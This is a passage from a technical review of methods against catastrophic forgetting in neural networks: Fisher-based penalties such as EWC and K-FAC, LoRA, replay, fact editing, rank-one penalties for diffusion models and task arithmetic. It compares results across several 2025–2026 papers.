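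Sliwa and colleagues penalised the adapter matrices $U$ and $V$ instead of their product. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured forgetting on three commonsense benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent over three seeds, with two values of λ for each penalty, one favouring the new task and one favouring the old ones. MIGU is a rival method that updates only some of the weights, chosen by the size of the layer's outputs.

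| Method | Old benchmarks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 ± 0.9 | 24.8 ± 0.7 |
| Uniform penalty, favouring new | 63.3 ± 0.4 | 24.8 ± 1.4 |
| Uniform penalty, favouring old | 65.7 ± 0.0 | 18.4 ± 3.6 |
| Diagonal Laplace, favouring new | 63.5 ± 0.4 | 25.3 ± 2.3 |
| Diagonal Laplace, favouring old | 64.9 ± 0.1 | 24.0 ± 1.7 |
| MIGU, favouring old | 63.8 ± 0.3 | 25.3 ± 1.1 |

The Laplace penalty recovered 4 points on the old benchmarks with almost no loss on the new task. A weak uniform penalty recovered 2.4 points with no loss, so the Fisher information accounts for only part of the gain over plain LoRA.

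K-FAC did no better than the diagonal here. Sliwa and colleagues suggest that K-FAC on the adapter matrices treats all the low-rank terms alike. A more basic problem is that they measure the curvature at LoRA's starting point, where $U=0$. Changing $V$ there has no effect on the output, so the Fisher information for $V$ is zero and the penalty acts on $U$ alone. Training can then halve $U$ and double $V$, which leaves $\Delta W$ unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter. Penalising $\Delta W$ itself, as Chen and Garner did, avoids this.

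### Proxy data for the Fisher

A diagonal penalty needs surprisingly little data. When Chen and Garner cut their sample from 20,000 examples to 20, old-data perplexity with the diagonal penalty barely changed. With K-FAC, on the smaller model and MNLI, it rose from 17.24 to 21.39, which was worse than with the diagonal. K-FAC still worked well with 200 examples, and Porrello and colleagues found that 128 to 256 examples per task were enough for their version of K-FAC.

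It is less clear which data the Fisher information should be measured on. Sliwa and colleagues had no access to Llama's pretraining data, so they used one batch from each of the three benchmarks they also used to measure forgetting. Using only WinoGrande or only ARC for the Fisher also reduced forgetting on all three. But all three test commonsense or school-level reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty would also protect an unrelated ability such as programming.

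Companies could remove the need for proxies by publishing curvature along with the weights, as both Sliwa and colleagues and Porrello and colleagues propose. Sliwa and colleagues say a company should first review the privacy of such a release. The squared-gradient averages that Li and colleagues recycled from the Adam optimiser would be the easiest to publish, since training produces them anyway. Li and colleagues ran their EWC tests only on networks of up to about 2 million weights.

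### Language models trained on new text

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to all the weights of a 2-billion-weight model while training it on Lithuanian web text. They computed the empirical Fisher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They trained with no penalty and with five values of λ from 100 to a trillion, then tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks in English and Lithuanian.

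Without a penalty, accuracy dropped, often below that of the original model. EWC reduced the loss on all seven English benchmarks and improved five of the seven Lithuanian ones. The model kept its mathematical ability only with λ above about a million, and at a trillion it hardly changed from the original. The experiment shows that a diagonal penalty on every weight is feasible at this size, but not that the Fisher information was responsible for the results, because there was no uniform penalty for comparison. The learning rate, 0.0002, is also high for training all the weights of such a model, and a lower one might have reduced forgetting by itself. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare EWC with any other continual-learning method.

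An alternative to a penalty is to freeze most of the model, as LoRA does. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on four tasks in sequence. Average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 15.5% to 16.4% with EWC, but final accuracy was higher with EWC, at 66% to 67% compared with 59.5%. If the forgetting figures are average drops on the first three tasks, average accuracy just after training on each task was about 79% with EWC and only about 60% with LoRA. LoRA's low forgetting would then be partly due to the model learning the tasks less well in the first place. Raising λ from 100 to 5,000 reduced EWC's forgetting by less than a point, which suggests that even the strongest penalty was too weak. The two methods were also run with different random seeds.

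*A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) searched much further, with λ from 4 to 4 million. At the top value, EWC eliminated forgetting on a set of probes of old knowledge but reduced learning by 0.021 nats (a nat is a unit of loss per token). The strongest uniform penalty also eliminated forgetting but reduced learning by 0.148 nats. The paper measures some of these reductions against unconstrained fine-tuning and others against its own method, so the comparison is rough. LoRA with a high learning rate forgot 0.26 to 0.28 nats.

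Some systems keep the anchor but use a uniform penalty instead of the Fisher information. *EVAF* (2026) updates a language model's adapters at selected moments, typically 3 to 8 times in 210 turns, using replay and a uniform penalty. Without the penalty, models of 1.1 billion weights or more collapsed. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) includes both a uniform and a diagonal Fisher penalty among its remedies for forgetting in a search model. It divides each penalty by the number of trainable weights, so its λ values are not comparable with those from papers that sum the terms.

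### A failure on brain scans

Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, report that their model forgot more with EWC than with no protection. They pretrained the model to reconstruct brain scans, then trained it in turn on healthy ageing, neurodegeneration, developmental and psychiatric conditions, and tumours. They measured image quality in decibels, where higher is better. With one image channel, the largest loss of quality on earlier data was 5.9 decibels with no protection and 10.2 with EWC. With two channels, the losses were 3.0 and 12.1. Their own method, which freezes the parts of the network that mattered most to earlier data, lost less than 1 decibel in both cases.

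EWC did well on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, scoring 0.835 with one channel against 0.829 for no protection and 0.810 for their method. SSIM was also the training loss for reconstruction. A Fisher penalty permits changes that barely affect the training loss, even if they make another measure of quality much worse. That may explain the pattern, though a badly chosen λ could also be the cause.

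### Editing facts with K-FAC

Ikram and colleagues use K-FAC to correct facts in a language model without damaging its other abilities. They avoid a penalty because it would need tuning. Instead they remove from each gradient the directions in which the old loss curves most:

1. Compute the factors $A$ and $G$ for each layer on a reference dataset that stands for the abilities to keep, and find their eigenvectors.
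2. Rotate the gradient of the editing loss into those eigenvectors. Each entry now belongs to one direction, whose curvature is an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $G$.
3. Set the entries with the highest curvature to zero and rotate back.

With saved curvature, 3,000 edits took six minutes on one GPU. On Llama and Qwen models, most edits succeeded, and the models' other abilities fell by less than 1% on average. In a small test where computing the exact Hessian was feasible, projecting with it preserved the old task best, and projecting with K-FAC came close.

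### A rank-one Fisher for image generators

The nearly parallel gradients of noise-removing image generators (diffusion models) make their empirical Fisher close to a matrix of rank one. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* builds a penalty from this. With $g$ the gradient of one example and $\mu$ the mean gradient, it is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\left(\mu^\top(\theta-\theta^*)\right)^2,\qquad c=\frac{\mathbb E\left[(\mu^\top g)^2\right]}{\lVert\mu\rVert^4}.$$

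A rank-one approximation of the Fisher takes as much storage as a diagonal one. On a generator small enough for the full empirical Fisher to fit in memory, the rank-one matrix came close to the full matrix at medium and high noise levels, while the diagonal captured almost none of it.

A penalty built from the mean gradient does not use the curvature in the Laplace approximation. For a linear denoiser with a squared loss, that curvature is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which depends only on the inputs and has a high rank. The mean gradient is zero at an exact minimum, so the penalty's direction comes from whatever error remains after training.

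The experiments trained generators from scratch on a sequence of tasks with two classes each, or 50 each for ImageNet at reduced resolution. Replay here means training the new model to match the old one on images the old one generated. The table gives the final Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
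|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 102.6 | 104.0 | 115.4 | 265.9 |
| Diagonal penalty | 62.2 | 99.9 | 128.6 | 86.1 |
| Rank-one penalty | 65.2 | 96.9 | 120.0 | 74.3 |
| Replay | 10.1 | 19.1 | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Replay and diagonal | 14.3 | 27.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Replay and rank-one | 7.6 | 15.4 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Joint training | 2.6 | 5.7 | 23.3 | 11.7 |

Neither penalty worked well alone. When added to replay, the rank-one penalty improved results on every dataset, while the diagonal penalty made them worse. Both penalties used a strength of λ = 15,000 throughout, so a weaker diagonal penalty might have done less harm. Approximations of rank two to five did no better than rank one, perhaps because the procedure for finding the extra directions did not converge.

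### Adding separately trained weight changes

A developer can also fine-tune one pretrained model on several tasks separately and add up the weight changes, a technique called task arithmetic. If $\theta_0$ denotes the pretrained weights and $\tau_t$ the change for task $t$, the combined model has weights $\theta_0+\sum_t\tau_t$. Each change disturbs what the others learned, and Porrello and colleagues use K-FAC to limit this disturbance.

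They replace the network with its linear approximation around $\theta_0$. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs for input $x$, adding $\tau_s$ moves the outputs for $x$ by exactly $J(x)\tau_s$. The average squared change on task $t$ is therefore

$$\tau_s^\top G_t\,\tau_s,\qquad G_t=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_x J(x)^\top J(x),$$

and $G_t$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix for a squared loss. Training on task $s$ penalises this quantity for all the other tasks. Everyone can compute the factors at $\theta_0$ and share them instead of the data, and the tasks can train in any order or at the same time. There is no posterior and no Taylor error, as long as the network really is linear.

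To keep storage constant, the method adds the tasks' factors together, a crude approximation that makes the penalty too strong in online Laplace. The excess strength matters less here, because every task has the same number of other tasks, so a single constant can correct it. Keeping the factors separate scored 0.7 points higher than adding them on the smallest image model and about the same on two other models.

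The table gives average accuracy in per cent on eight image datasets after plain addition, for three sizes of the pretrained image model CLIP. All rows except the last use the linear approximation.

| Training | Small (B/32) | Medium (B/16) | Large (L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 76.7 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Diagonal penalty | 80.1 | 82.9 | 87.9 |
| K-FAC penalty | 85.8 | 88.3 | 91.6 |
| Penalty computed from the other tasks' data | 85.0 | 88.2 | 90.9 |
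| A separate model for each task | 90.9 | 92.4 | 93.8 |

K-FAC matched the method that needs the other tasks' data and took about a third of its training time. Computing the factors for all eight tasks took four minutes. On six language tasks with T5, a text model, the method that needs the other tasks' data reached 81.3%, K-FAC reached 78.7%, and training without a penalty reached 76.9%. The gain is less certain in ordinary networks, which are not linear. When Porrello and colleagues trained only the attention layers of the medium model and simply added the changes, K-FAC raised accuracy from 22.8% to 59.0%. When they rescaled the changes using validation data, accuracy was 80.4% without K-FAC and 84.3% with it.

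### Replay in practice

All of these uses of EWC and K-FAC are research tests, and none of the papers reports a deployed product that relies on either method. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Super with replay instead. The developers mixed the new data with part of Nemotron's published post-training data, text that the original model generated, and extended reasoning traces. A language model can generate samples of what it learned, so lack of access to the pretraining data is less of an obstacle to replay than advocates of weight penalties usually assume.

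*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models. It also finds that a small model pretrained on a large dataset may have no spare capacity, and so must overwrite something to learn anything new. Neither replay nor a penalty on the weights can get around this limit.

Replay can also weaken learning of the new material. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on material from clinical guidelines, using general English web text as replay data in place of the original pretraining data. On the smaller of two training sets, average accuracy on five unrelated benchmarks fell by 1.9 points with full fine-tuning, 6.0 with LoRA and 1.4 when half the data were replay. On the larger set, the losses were 4.7, 7.7 and 4.5 points. But replay lowered scores on the medical tests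 by up to 6 points.
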